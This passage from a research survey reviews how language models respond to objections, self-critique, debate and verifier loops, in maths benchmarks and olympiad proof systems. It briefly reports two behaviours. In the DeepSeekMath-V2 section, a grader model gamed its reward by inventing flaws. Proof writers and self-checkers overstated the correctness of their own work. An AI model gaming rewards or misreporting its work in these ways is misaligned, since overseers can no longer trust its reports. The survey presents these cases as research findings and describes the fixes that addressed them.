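| Ended right when only the challenger was right | 84.1 → 53.3 | 93.2 → 55.4 |
| Hold rate | 72 → 94 | 53 → 93 |
| Repair rate | 45 → 28 | 52 → 32 |
| First answers right | 68.2 → 72.9 | 40.1 → 58.4 |
| Final answers right | 63.5 → 75.8 | 52.1 → 67.4 |

The training greatly raised the hold rate but lowered the repair rate. This raised Qwen's final accuracy by 12.3 points, but much of that gain didn't require any skill at judging arguments. The trained Qwen would have scored 72.9% if it had always kept its first answer. Changing answers in response to challenges raised accuracy above that of the first answers by about 3 points for Qwen and 9 for Gemma.

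Abbasloo and Cheng tested whether judgement had also improved by giving the trained and untrained models the same first answers and objections. They scored each model by averaging the share of right answers it kept and the share of right objections it accepted. If a model had only become more stubborn, the first share would rise and the second would fall by as much, leaving the average unchanged. The average rose by 5.1 points for Qwen and 17.2 for Gemma.

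As a more direct check on the nine benchmarks, they also adjusted the untrained models' output probabilities until those models changed their answers as rarely as the trained ones. With objections from two outside models, the trained Qwen still scored 12.4 and 8.3 points higher than its untrained version, and the trained Gemma 7.5 and 4.4. The trained models therefore accepted fewer objections and were also better at choosing which to accept.

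Training doesn't always produce this kind of improvement. Other researchers had trained a Llama model to resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion. In Abbasloo and Cheng's test, that model's rate of keeping right answers was 15.1 points higher than the original Llama's, but its rate of accepting right objections was 14.7 points lower, so its overall judgement was about the same. One run of Self-Disagreement on the same Llama raised the average of these two rates by 5.9 points, although the two models had learned from different data.

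### What a trained model gains from arguing with itself

The trained Qwen's accuracy on the 327 questions rose from 73.0% to 73.4% with its own objections, while the trained Gemma's fell from 58.5% to 57.7%. On the nine benchmarks, Qwen gained 0.3 points and Gemma gained 0.9. Someone who only wants right answers could therefore ask the trained model once and skip the other two passes.

The published rate of abandoned answers shows why the gain is so small. In runs with varied objections, the untrained Qwen abandoned a right answer on 10.3% of all questions, and the trained one did so on 1.0%. If the first answers were as accurate as in the main test, training raised the hold rate from about 85% to 99% but lowered the repair rate from about 15% to 6%. The trained model has mostly learned to keep its right answers when it argues against them, and it rarely abandons its wrong ones. Further rounds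 don't help. After three, Qwen's accuracy was 72.0% and Gemma's 52.4%, both lower than after one.

Objections from a strong outside model are far more useful. About 53% of the first answers that Qwen had to defend or abandon were correct. With objections from Gemini-3.8-flash, a Google model, the trained Qwen answered 66.4% of the benchmark questions correctly, while the untrained Qwen, given the same answers and objections, scored 52.3%. The training seems most valuable when objections come from a source with knowledge the model lacks, such as a user or a stronger model.

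### Why reflection and voting did not match it

Abbasloo and Cheng compared Self-Disagreement with other ways of training Qwen and with methods that only use more computation. The table shows the average accuracy on the nine benchmarks before and after the model read its own objection.

| Method | First answer | After the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Untrained, with one more review at the end | 53.3 | 50.1 |
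| Untrained, with a vote among 64 final answers | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| Trained to give a right first answer | 54.1 | 50.1 |
| Trained to revise, without an objection | 54.2 | 50.8 |
| Trained to judge and revise its own answer | 54.9 | 52.4 |
| SCoRe, an earlier self-correction method | 55.3 | 53.2 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 |

Every kind of training improved the first answer, but only Self-Disagreement avoided a loss, so a model can become more accurate without getting better at handling a challenge. Some of Self-Disagreement's advantage is unsurprising, because none of the other models in the table had been trained to answer objections.

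The extra review failed because the model kept the answer it had just given 95% of the time in the 327-question test. The vote failed because the model cast all 64 votes after reading an objection, so voting mostly reinforced its tendency to give in. The vote scored 52.2%, below the 53.3% for a single first answer. The comparison doesn't include the usual baseline, a vote among independent first answers given without any objection. It therefore shows that voting can't undo the damage of an objection, but leaves open whether Self-Disagreement produces right answers more often than ordinary voting.

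### Taking the content out of the objection

Another version of the training replaced the antithesis with a fixed passage. It said the solution was "not framed rigorously" and might contain a subtle oversight, but it named no error and proposed no answer. This version scored 2.7 points higher than the untrained model on the benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for the full method. Practice at being contradicted therefore seems to account for nearly half of the full method's gain.

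The rest may not come entirely from the content of the arguments. The fixed passage proposes no answer, so the program always counts it as incorrect, and the model never meets a challenge that it should accept. The experiment removed both the arguments and every case where the model should accept a challenge, so it can't separate their effects.

When the larger Qwen3-14B wrote the objections during training, the gain was 5.1 points, slightly less than when the model being trained wrote its own.

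The verdict helps mainly because the model has to state it. When Abbasloo and Cheng required a verdict but didn't reward the model for getting it right, Qwen abandoned a right answer on 2.9% of questions, compared with 1.0% with the full reward and 10.3% without training. Rewarding only right first and final answers, with no verdict or penalties, gave a final accuracy of 68.2% on the 327-question test, compared with 72.2% for the full reward. Each of these two accuracies comes from one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

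### Learning to revise without an objection

SCoRe, the closest competitor in the comparison, comes from Google DeepMind's *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts with a Gemini model whose accuracy on competition maths fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when a prompt said that its solution might contain an error. The model changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of the problems and wrong answers to right ones on 4.6%, so it kept 70% of its right answers (the hold rate) and corrected 10% of its wrong ones (the repair rate).

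Training a model to imitate its own successful corrections didn't work. In one version, the model's second answers were 14.2 points less accurate than its first. When examples in which a right answer stays the same were added, the second answers were only 0.4 points more accurate than the first. Another version, trained on wrong answers paired with right ones and on right answers left unchanged, stopped correcting altogether and scored 55.0% both times. One reason for these failures was that the examples contained the old model's mistakes, while the model started to make different ones as training changed it.

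SCoRe therefore trains the model on the mistakes it is currently making, in two stages. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the model would have written before this training. This prevents the model from improving only its first answer and then repeating it. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, with a bonus for improvement between them. In Abbasloo and Cheng's version, the bonus is ten times the change in score, so correcting a wrong answer adds 10 and spoiling a right one subtracts 10.

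Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on maths by 15.6 points. The untrained model lost 11.2 points on its second attempt, so the trained one gained about 4.4, more than the trained Qwen and Gemma gained from their own objections. But SCoRe doesn't teach a model to withstand an argument. In Abbasloo and Cheng's test, a Qwen trained this way kept 49.1% of its right answers when the challenger was wrong, while the untrained model kept 53.3%.

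### Learning from two conflicting solutions

A model can also train on disagreements between its own independent attempts, without being told to object. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model solves a maths problem eight times. In the better of the method's two versions, a script picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and shows them to the model in random order. The model then answers again. It receives a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, both on the original attempts and after reading the pair.

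The aim is to make debate among copies more useful. Choi and colleagues had shown that debate leaves the average belief in the right answer unchanged if copies merely count one another's answers. Liu and colleagues add a term for what a copy learns from examining the arguments. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a copy has a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, and reads three answers that are each right with probability 2/3. Suppose it also distributes one extra unit of weight according to its own assessment. If it puts 0.8 of that unit on the right answer, its expected belief becomes

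(2 + 0.8 + 2) / (3 + 1 + 3) = 4.8 / 7 ≈ 0.686

Without the assessment it would have stayed at 0.667. The gain is small and shrinks in later rounds because the same extra unit is added to a growing total.

The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests for five copies, first with a vote among their initial answers and then after one round of debate.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote → debate | Self-debate training: vote → debate |
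|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 33.6 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 → 53.6 | 56.7 → 61.6 |

Reading other solutions became clearly more useful to the two larger models. The comparison with voting is again unequal, because a round of debate takes ten responses and the vote only five. When the vote used 32 answers on three of the tests and four on the other, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 65.0%, more than it scored with debate. The paper doesn't include a vote among ten answers, so it doesn't show whether debate is more accurate than voting at matched compute. The training also raised the same model's single-answer accuracy without debate, from 52.7% to 56.3%.

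### Training without an answer key

All three methods need questions with known answers. Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge that they don't know whether their method would work on a legal argument or a policy question, where no program can check the verdict. Their main comparisons cover only two base models. They applied the method to four other models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and final accuracy rose in all four, by 2.3 to 15.1 points. But none of the models was close to the most capable ones available, and all the evidence comes from one research group at Microsoft. Even after training, the two main models found the right answer only about 4% of the time when they and the challenger both started out wrong.

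The outcome of a debate can replace an answer key in training. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have three copies of a model answer a question and revise once after reading one another's reasoning. The training then treats responses that end on the majority's answer as good and the others as bad. In the most successful versions, the model learns to prefer the majority's whole line of reasoning to the minority's.

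This training raised the debate accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 32.8% to 59.7% on competition maths. The starting score was low partly because the researchers limited responses to 256 tokens, which cut off many solutions. Some of the improvement came from learning to finish within that limit. For the smallest model, the share of unreadable answers on school maths fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. Samanta and colleagues found that the gains persisted without the limit, so shorter answers can't be the whole explanation.

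The debate itself seems to contribute to the gains from training. The Llama model's single-answer accuracy on competition maths rose by 17.1 points with debate, but by only 3.7 when the researchers used the majority among independent answers as the label and kept the same preference-learning method. For the smallest model, however, a different training method that also used independent answers did slightly better than debate.

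This method teaches the model almost the opposite of what Self-Disagreement teaches. Self-Disagreement rewards a copy of the model for holding a right answer against a mistaken challenger, but this method treats a copy that holds a right answer against two mistaken copies as a bad example and makes its reasoning less likely. The method depends on the majority usually being right, and when copies share a mistake, the training reinforces it.

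## Reasoning models that reconsider within a single pass

Many recent models argue against their own answers without being prompted to. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these reasoning models to write at length before answering, and in that writing the models propose answers, object to them and sometimes start again. In the shop example, a reasoning model might write that the two changes cancel, notice that the cut applies to the higher price, and then answer "4% lower". A single pass can therefore contain a thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis, which was rare in the models researchers tested in 2023.

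When reasoning models reconsider an answer within a single pass, they mostly confirm the first one they reached, though reconsidering still raises accuracy on maths problems by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Direct tests of adding a further critique or debate pass to these models are hard to find. The closest one found no reliable gain, but it used only 100 questions per subject.

### How training produces objections

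The reward in this kind of training doesn't have to mention objections. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. The reward was

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

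where the format score only checks that the reasoning and the answer are in the right places. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The model also began to ask itself questions and contradict its earlier suggestions more often. Passages that reconciled conflicting views hardly became more common, so the model seems to have learned to drop one approach for another more than to combine them.

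Kim and colleagues also compared two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with conventional models from the same families on 8,262 problems. They used a Gemini model to label the reasoning that each model wrote before its answer. When the reasoning was of similar length, R1 was more likely than its conventional counterpart to pose a question and answer it, by 34.5 percentage points, and to shift perspective, by 21.3 points. Conventional models of every size rarely did either.

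### How often the answer changes

A reasoning trace can read like a debate and still end with the first answer it reached. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often the answer changed. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of competition maths problems. Another model went through each trace line by line and marked every place where the text reached an answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% of them correct. The researchers counted the text between one marked answer and the next as a reflection, which they called confirmatory if the answer stayed the same and corrective if a wrong answer became right.

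More than 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. These percentages understate how useful reconsideration was, because most first answers were already right and a trace that repeats a right answer five times adds several confirmations to the count.

The repair rate is more informative, and the published accuracies give a minimum for it. If accuracy rises from *a* to *b*, the model must have repaired at least (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) of its wrong first answers. The table shows averages over the eight models, in percent.

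| Test | First answer right | Final answer right | Minimum repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 5 |
| AMC | 88.5 | 89.0 | 5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2 | 75.1 | 19 |
| MATH-500 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 42 |

On MATH-500, the easiest set, the models apparently repaired at least two-fifths of their wrong first answers. Some of these repairs may only reflect grading errors. Many MATH-500 answers are expressions, unlike AIME answers, which are whole numbers, and the grading program may have rejected correct first answers that the marking model copied in an unusual form. Only 9% of first answers were graded as wrong, so even a low rate of such errors would affect this result.

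Reflections took up between 17% and 48% of each model's tokens. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas Kim and colleagues found more debate-like exchanges on hard problems. The two findings are compatible because Kang and colleagues counted only what came after the first answer. A model may produce more debate-like exchanges before it first answers a hard problem, and more reflections after it first answers an easy one.

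Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in three 32-billion-parameter models, on science and general-knowledge questions as well as maths. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times on average. Like Kang and colleagues, they didn't count errors that a model catches before it first states an answer, such as a wrong intermediate sum, so both studies may miss much of the benefit of reconsidering.

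### Backtracking and accuracy

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined whether the hesitation in a trace is real or only a style of writing. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from the model's internal activity partway through the reasoning. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before a reader could tell from the text. On graduate-level science questions, its predictions improved more gradually as the reasoning progressed.

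Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted strongly, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. However, the results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same moment as the backtracking.

A real change of mind can still be a mistake. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to look for changes of strategy in more than a million traces, mostly from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model reached the right answer in 2.6% of the traces where it changed strategy and 16.4% of those where it didn't.

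That comparison exaggerates the harm because it combines three tasks. The model changed strategy most often on sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved either way. On maths alone, accuracy was 14.4% when the model changed strategy and 32.7% when it didn't, a gap of 18 points. Comparing traces on the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points, so much of the original gap arose because the model changed strategy more often on problems it found hard.

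The paper's figures for DeepSeek-R1 are less reliable. One analysis found changes of strategy in about 5% of R1's traces, and another found them in at most 0.25%. R1 also solved little more than half of the MATH-500 problems, whereas Kang and colleagues found that a later version solved 98.4%.

Other studies differ on whether backtracking is associated with right or wrong answers. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on 60 AIME problems. Wrong traces contained more revision than right ones at the same relative point, and more bursts of revision began late in them. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in its internal states instead of in text. The model reversed its answer on 32% of questions, and its accuracy on those was 34% higher than on the rest. None of these comparisons can settle whether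 backtracking helps, since it could be a response to failure or a cause of success.

### Cutting and steering the reasoning

Interventions give better evidence. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached its first answer. The model used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. This 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points the model gained between its first and final answers in the uncut traces, so the later reasoning probably causes that gain. Boppana and colleagues instead stopped a model when the probe predicted its answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

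Cheng and colleagues changed how confident the model was. At each proposed answer, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted its average internal activity at low ratings from the average at high ratings. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model writes, a technique called steering, makes it more confident, and subtracting it makes it less so:

*h*′ = *h* + α × (average *h* at high confidence − average *h* at low confidence)

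Here *h* is the internal activity at one point in the model and α sets the strength. When the researchers raised confidence after an answer had appeared, the model proposed answers 4.2 fewer times and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average. Lowering confidence added 2,511 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, partly because the researchers chose strengths that kept it nearly constant.

Raising confidence from the beginning was riskier. It shortened traces by 8% to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. On AIME 2026, Olmo 3 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, a difference of only six traces out of 120. Waiting for 5,000 tokens before steering brought Olmo 3 back to 79.2%, but another model did slightly worse with the delay than without it.

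To encourage more internal dispute, Kim and colleagues strengthened a feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's output). The model's accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model checked a result against the target 5.8 more times per problem but backtracked only 0.9 more times.

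Countdown suits this intervention because a player can check any attempt by calculating its value. The same property helped models repair SAT puzzles when a separate prompt asked for a review. A result from one feature in one small model is not enough to conclude that more dispute would help on questions where errors are hard to recognise. The result also doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because an attempt that misses the Countdown target isn't yet an answer, and doubt seems more useful while a model is still searching than after it has settled on an answer.

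### Learning from traces with more reflection

Models learn more from traces that contain many reflections, which is puzzling if reflections rarely correct anything. Kang and colleagues tested this by training two conventional models on traces cut after the first, second or a later answer, up to the sixth. Each training set had the same number of tokens. With traces from Qwen3-8B, cutting at the sixth answer instead of the first raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3. They suggest that the longer traces may help because they show several ways to solve the same problem.

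In another experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from none to all. Raising the share did not make the trained models better at replacing a wrong answer with a right one. Kumar and colleagues had also found that a model learned little from imitating successful corrections. In two other models that Kang and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer. First-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflections rose by 0.3 and 0.1 points.

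### Adding another pass

Some researchers have prompted a second pass on top of the model's own reconsideration. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked their small Qwen model each question again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The published counts imply that 77% of right first answers stayed right (the hold rate) and 23% of wrong ones were corrected (the repair rate). At those rates, the second pass would lower accuracy once more than about 51% of first answers were right, and strong reasoning models get over 90% on this test. The cue could also have gone into the first prompt, and the study doesn't compare the second pass with a vote.

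*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It ran ten copies of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. Each copy answered once and then revised its answer twice, either alone or after reading the other copies' reasoning, and a vote decided the final answer. MMLU-Hard consists of questions on subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

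| Method | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| Vote among ten | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| Self-correction, then a vote | 73.6 | 87.0 |
| Debate, then a vote | 72.0 | 90.0 |

Each test had 100 questions, and the researchers put the margin of error at up to 9.8 points. Debate beat the vote by four questions on MMLU-Hard and did slightly worse than the vote on GSM-Hard.

The copies changed only 2% to 6% of their answers in each round of debate, compared with 20% to 70% for models without this kind of reasoning. On MMLU-Hard, they corrected more answers than they spoiled. In the first round of revision, 3.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. Long reasoning seems to keep a model from changing its answer too easily, but it also gives debate less room to change the result.

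The paper reports that debate on MMLU-Hard uses about 21,500 tokens per question, compared with 1,500 for one answer. That figure probably covers only the last round, because ten single answers take about 14,700 tokens, more than the 13,200 reported for self-correction. If the second round used as many tokens as the third, the whole debate used around 58,000, about four times as many as the vote.

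Other studies are no more encouraging about simply asking a model to reconsider. Li and colleagues found that Pangu-7B, in its thinking mode, became less accurate when it reviewed its own code, and Abbasloo found that requiring objections lowered even O3's score. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points from self-refinement, although it could improve its answers effectively on AIME 2024.

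*The Sequential Edge* (2025), by contrast, argues that successive attempts, each building on the last, outperform a vote among independent attempts using the same amount of compute. Its method also gives more weight to answers in which the model was more confident, so revision may not account for all of the improvement.

A better-informed checker may help more than having the model check its own answer again. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a verifier to judge solutions and give feedback for revising them. With enough computation spent on verification, Qwen3-8B outperformed Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) changed only the checker, using the same candidate answers and prompt. A model judged its own reasoning sound about ten times as often as an independent checker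 did, which made self-checking worse than no check.

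## Proof-writing pipelines with a separate checking step

Repeated criticism has produced some of its largest gains in proof writing, even when the same model writes and checks the proof. The best-known test is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Graders require a complete proof, not just a correct answer. In 2025, three models earned between 21% and 38% of the points when they picked the best of 32 attempts, but each solved five of the six problems with a checking loop. The loop uses much more computation than a three-pass pipeline, and few published comparisons adjust for the difference.

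### Bug reports and five clean checks

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model for every step:

1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt puts rigour first and allows a partial result if the model can't find a full proof.
2. The model reviews its draft and improves it.
3. Under a different prompt, the model checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report.
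4. The model can review the report and delete objections that are wrong. This step is optional.
5. The model corrects the solution, which then goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

The draft, the bug report and the correction correspond to thesis, antithesis and synthesis, but the checker may approve the draft. The checker's prompt prohibits repairs and defines two kinds of fault. A critical error breaks the argument. For example, a solution might infer A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which is invalid because 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. A justification gap is a step that may be true but needs a better argument. When the checker finds one, it assumes the step holds and checks the rest.

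The pipeline solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 with each of three models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had the same models write 32 solutions to each problem and pick their own best one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang give no IMO score for a single attempt, but they found that the first drafts they sampled were low quality. MathArena measured single attempts at a 2025 competition for university students. Gemini scored 57.7% alone, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human contestants, and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have placed it third.

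The university result is the stronger evidence, because outsiders ran the test and the contest took place after the code came out. Neither comparison used matched compute. An accepted proof takes at least seven calls (a draft, an improvement and five checks), and Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution. Some of the gain may also come from the extra reasoning tokens, since Gemini could use at most 32,768 per call and nearly always used them all on the first draft.

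Majority voting, the usual baseline, is little use for proofs, because counting matching final answers doesn't show which proof is complete. The natural alternative to a revision loop is therefore to generate many drafts and use a good checker to choose among them.

### Training a grader and grading its reports

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to be that checker. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The model learned to write a report on each proof and predict its score. At first the reward depended only on the format and on how close the predicted score was to the mathematicians' score, so the model could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the correct low score and describing a flaw that wasn't there.

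To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the faults in a report exist and justify the score. The reward became

reward = format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

where *s* is the mathematicians' score, *s*′ the predicted score and *m* the meta-verifier's rating of the report. The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings itself, so they are weaker evidence than ratings by mathematicians would be.

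Shao and colleagues then used the checker to train a proof writer. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the writer tended to call the proof correct even where the checker easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment too, weighting the proof at 0.76 and the assessment at 0.24. For a worthless proof, the model receives 0.24 if it accurately reports the faults and nothing if it calls the proof complete. It receives 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment.

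For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which takes 4,160 calls. It then selects the 64 best proofs and revises each one eight times, using a different report each time, to produce 512 new proofs. If each of these also gets 64 checks, one round of revision takes about 33,000 calls. The search runs for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the resulting proofs, which solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

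### Why an objection to a proof can be settled

Each step of a proof has to follow from the problem, earlier steps or known results, so a reader can test an objection to one step without solving the whole problem again. Huang and Yang's pipeline failed with all three models on the sixth problem of IMO 2025, which is about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's attempt relied on the assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares. A tile that is left of the uncovered square in one row and right of it in another is a counterexample.

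*AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such refutations by computer. It searches small cases for counterexamples to a claimed bound, and uses a computer algebra program to look for discrepancies in a claimed algebraic result. A counterexample refutes the claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the claim is true.

The critic also applies a fixed standard, whether the step follows, so an objection can't succeed just because another answer sounds plausible. If the critic reports a gap that isn't there, the writer can spell out the step and submit the proof again. Huang and Yang compare this to peer review, where authors rewrite a passage that a referee misunderstood. A false objection then makes the proof longer or clearer, whereas on a multiple-choice question it often makes the model abandon the right option.

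Suppose instead that a model without internet access is asked for a minor novelist's birth year. It answers 1871, and the critique gives 1874 instead. Neither date can be derived from the prompt, so the final answer can draw only on the memory that produced both dates. In tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 became less accurate on HotpotQA after reviewing its answers twice without the passages.

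Revision also risks less in proof pipelines, where correct first drafts can be rare. If only one draft in ten is correct, a pipeline that spoils 9% of its correct drafts breaks even by repairing 1% of the wrong ones. A search that keeps old drafts in a pool, as DeepSeekMath-V2's does, can return to a good one after a bad revision.

Requiring a proof to pass several checks reduces the risk of accepting a flawed one. If each check finds a certain flaw 60% of the time and the checks are independent, five checks all miss it about 1% of the time. A correct proof that each check wrongly faults 10% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. After a wrong rejection, the loop can spend more time revising the proof and trying again, but it stops once it accepts a proof, even a flawed one.

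### Mistakes that repeated checks miss

Checks by the same model aren't independent, because it may overlook the same flaw every time. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for a system that works only in ordinary language. The system uses three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the public model and two with further training in proofs. In the first round it writes 384 proofs per problem, and the two further-trained versions each check every proof eight times. It accepts a proof only if all 16 checks give full marks. Otherwise it writes 192 revisions per round, for up to eight rounds.

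The system entered IMO 2026, where official graders gave it 30 points, one more than a gold medal required. The run used 2.31 billion tokens. The four proofs it had accepted all received full marks. For the other two problems it submitted its highest-rated proofs, which got one point each. Its own checkers had rated both proofs higher, and so did a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which shows that models from different companies can make the same grading mistake.

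Moshkov and colleagues also compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs from a set of 30 practice problems, using the jury's grades as the standard. The unanimous rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the right ones. When 14 favourable checks out of 16 were enough, the rule accepted 17.0% of the wrong proofs and rejected 59.4% of the right ones. One wrong proof passed unanimously even though a counterexample refutes its answer. The public model also gave this proof full marks all eight times, so a rule requiring 24 favourable checks out of 24 would still have accepted it.

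The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether revision helps more than extra drafts. At the IMO, three of the four successful proofs came from the first round, before the system revised anything. Revision seems more useful on the practice problems. With one of the trained versions working alone, a round of 128 revisions raised the number of accepted problems from 7 to 12. In a related test, 128 more fresh drafts from the same version raised it only from 13 to 14. But the two tests used different acceptance rules, and the researchers had deliberately included ten problems that an earlier run solved only after two or more rounds of revision, which favours revision.

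Drafts from a different model also helped more than extra drafts from the same one. Doubling the first version's drafts raised the jury's total for the 30 problems from 135 to 139 points. Using about the same number of tokens for drafts from the other trained version raised it to 159.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof avoids the problem of shared blind spots. The writer expresses the argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step obeys the rules of logic. The kernel rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks, even in a proof that nobody could read through. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians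 confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

At IMO 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The best AI scores a year earlier were 35 out of 42. HOA (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026, *Humanize Olympiad Agents*) appears to be the strongest 2026 system with a published method. It solved all six IMO problems in Lean and all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formalized Putnam competition problems.

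In HOA, a worker model writes a proof and a separate reviewer session compares it with the original problem. The reviewer doesn't see the worker's reasoning and can't edit the proof, so it can't fix a fault without reporting it. A program then runs Lean's kernel and confirms that the proof adds no forbidden axioms (statements Lean accepts without proof). If either check fails, the worker gets the findings and tries again. The worker can also look up lemmas from earlier accepted proofs.

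The table shows how many problems each model solved in one direct call, as a single agent that could run programs, and with HOA. The Putnam columns cover 50 problems and are provisional.

| Model | IMO, single agent | IMO, HOA | Putnam, direct call | Putnam, single agent | Putnam, HOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
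| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 13 |

GPT-5.6 made most of its progress on the Putnam problems once it could run programs, before it had a reviewer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, needed the full system. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained nothing on the IMO, perhaps because a reviewer can find a gap in a proof without supplying the idea needed to fill it.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on 100 research-level problems. As a single agent, it solved 34 in about 30 hours and no more in the remaining 120. With HOA, it solved 63 in 150 hours, counting only the worker's time. More time alone wasn't enough for the single agent to match this. However, the study didn't equalize computation between the two setups or separate the effects of the reviewer, the stored lemmas and the kernel.

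The kernel can't check whether the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. If a translator writes "for some number" where the problem has "for every number", a valid proof of the easier statement will pass. HOA's program therefore compares the theorem with a trusted Lean version of the problem, but someone has to get that version right. In *Magenta* (2026), an extra model compares the problem and informal solution with the Lean statement and proof, and rejects the result if they don't match. This model can make the same mistakes as any other, but a person can check its work on the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.
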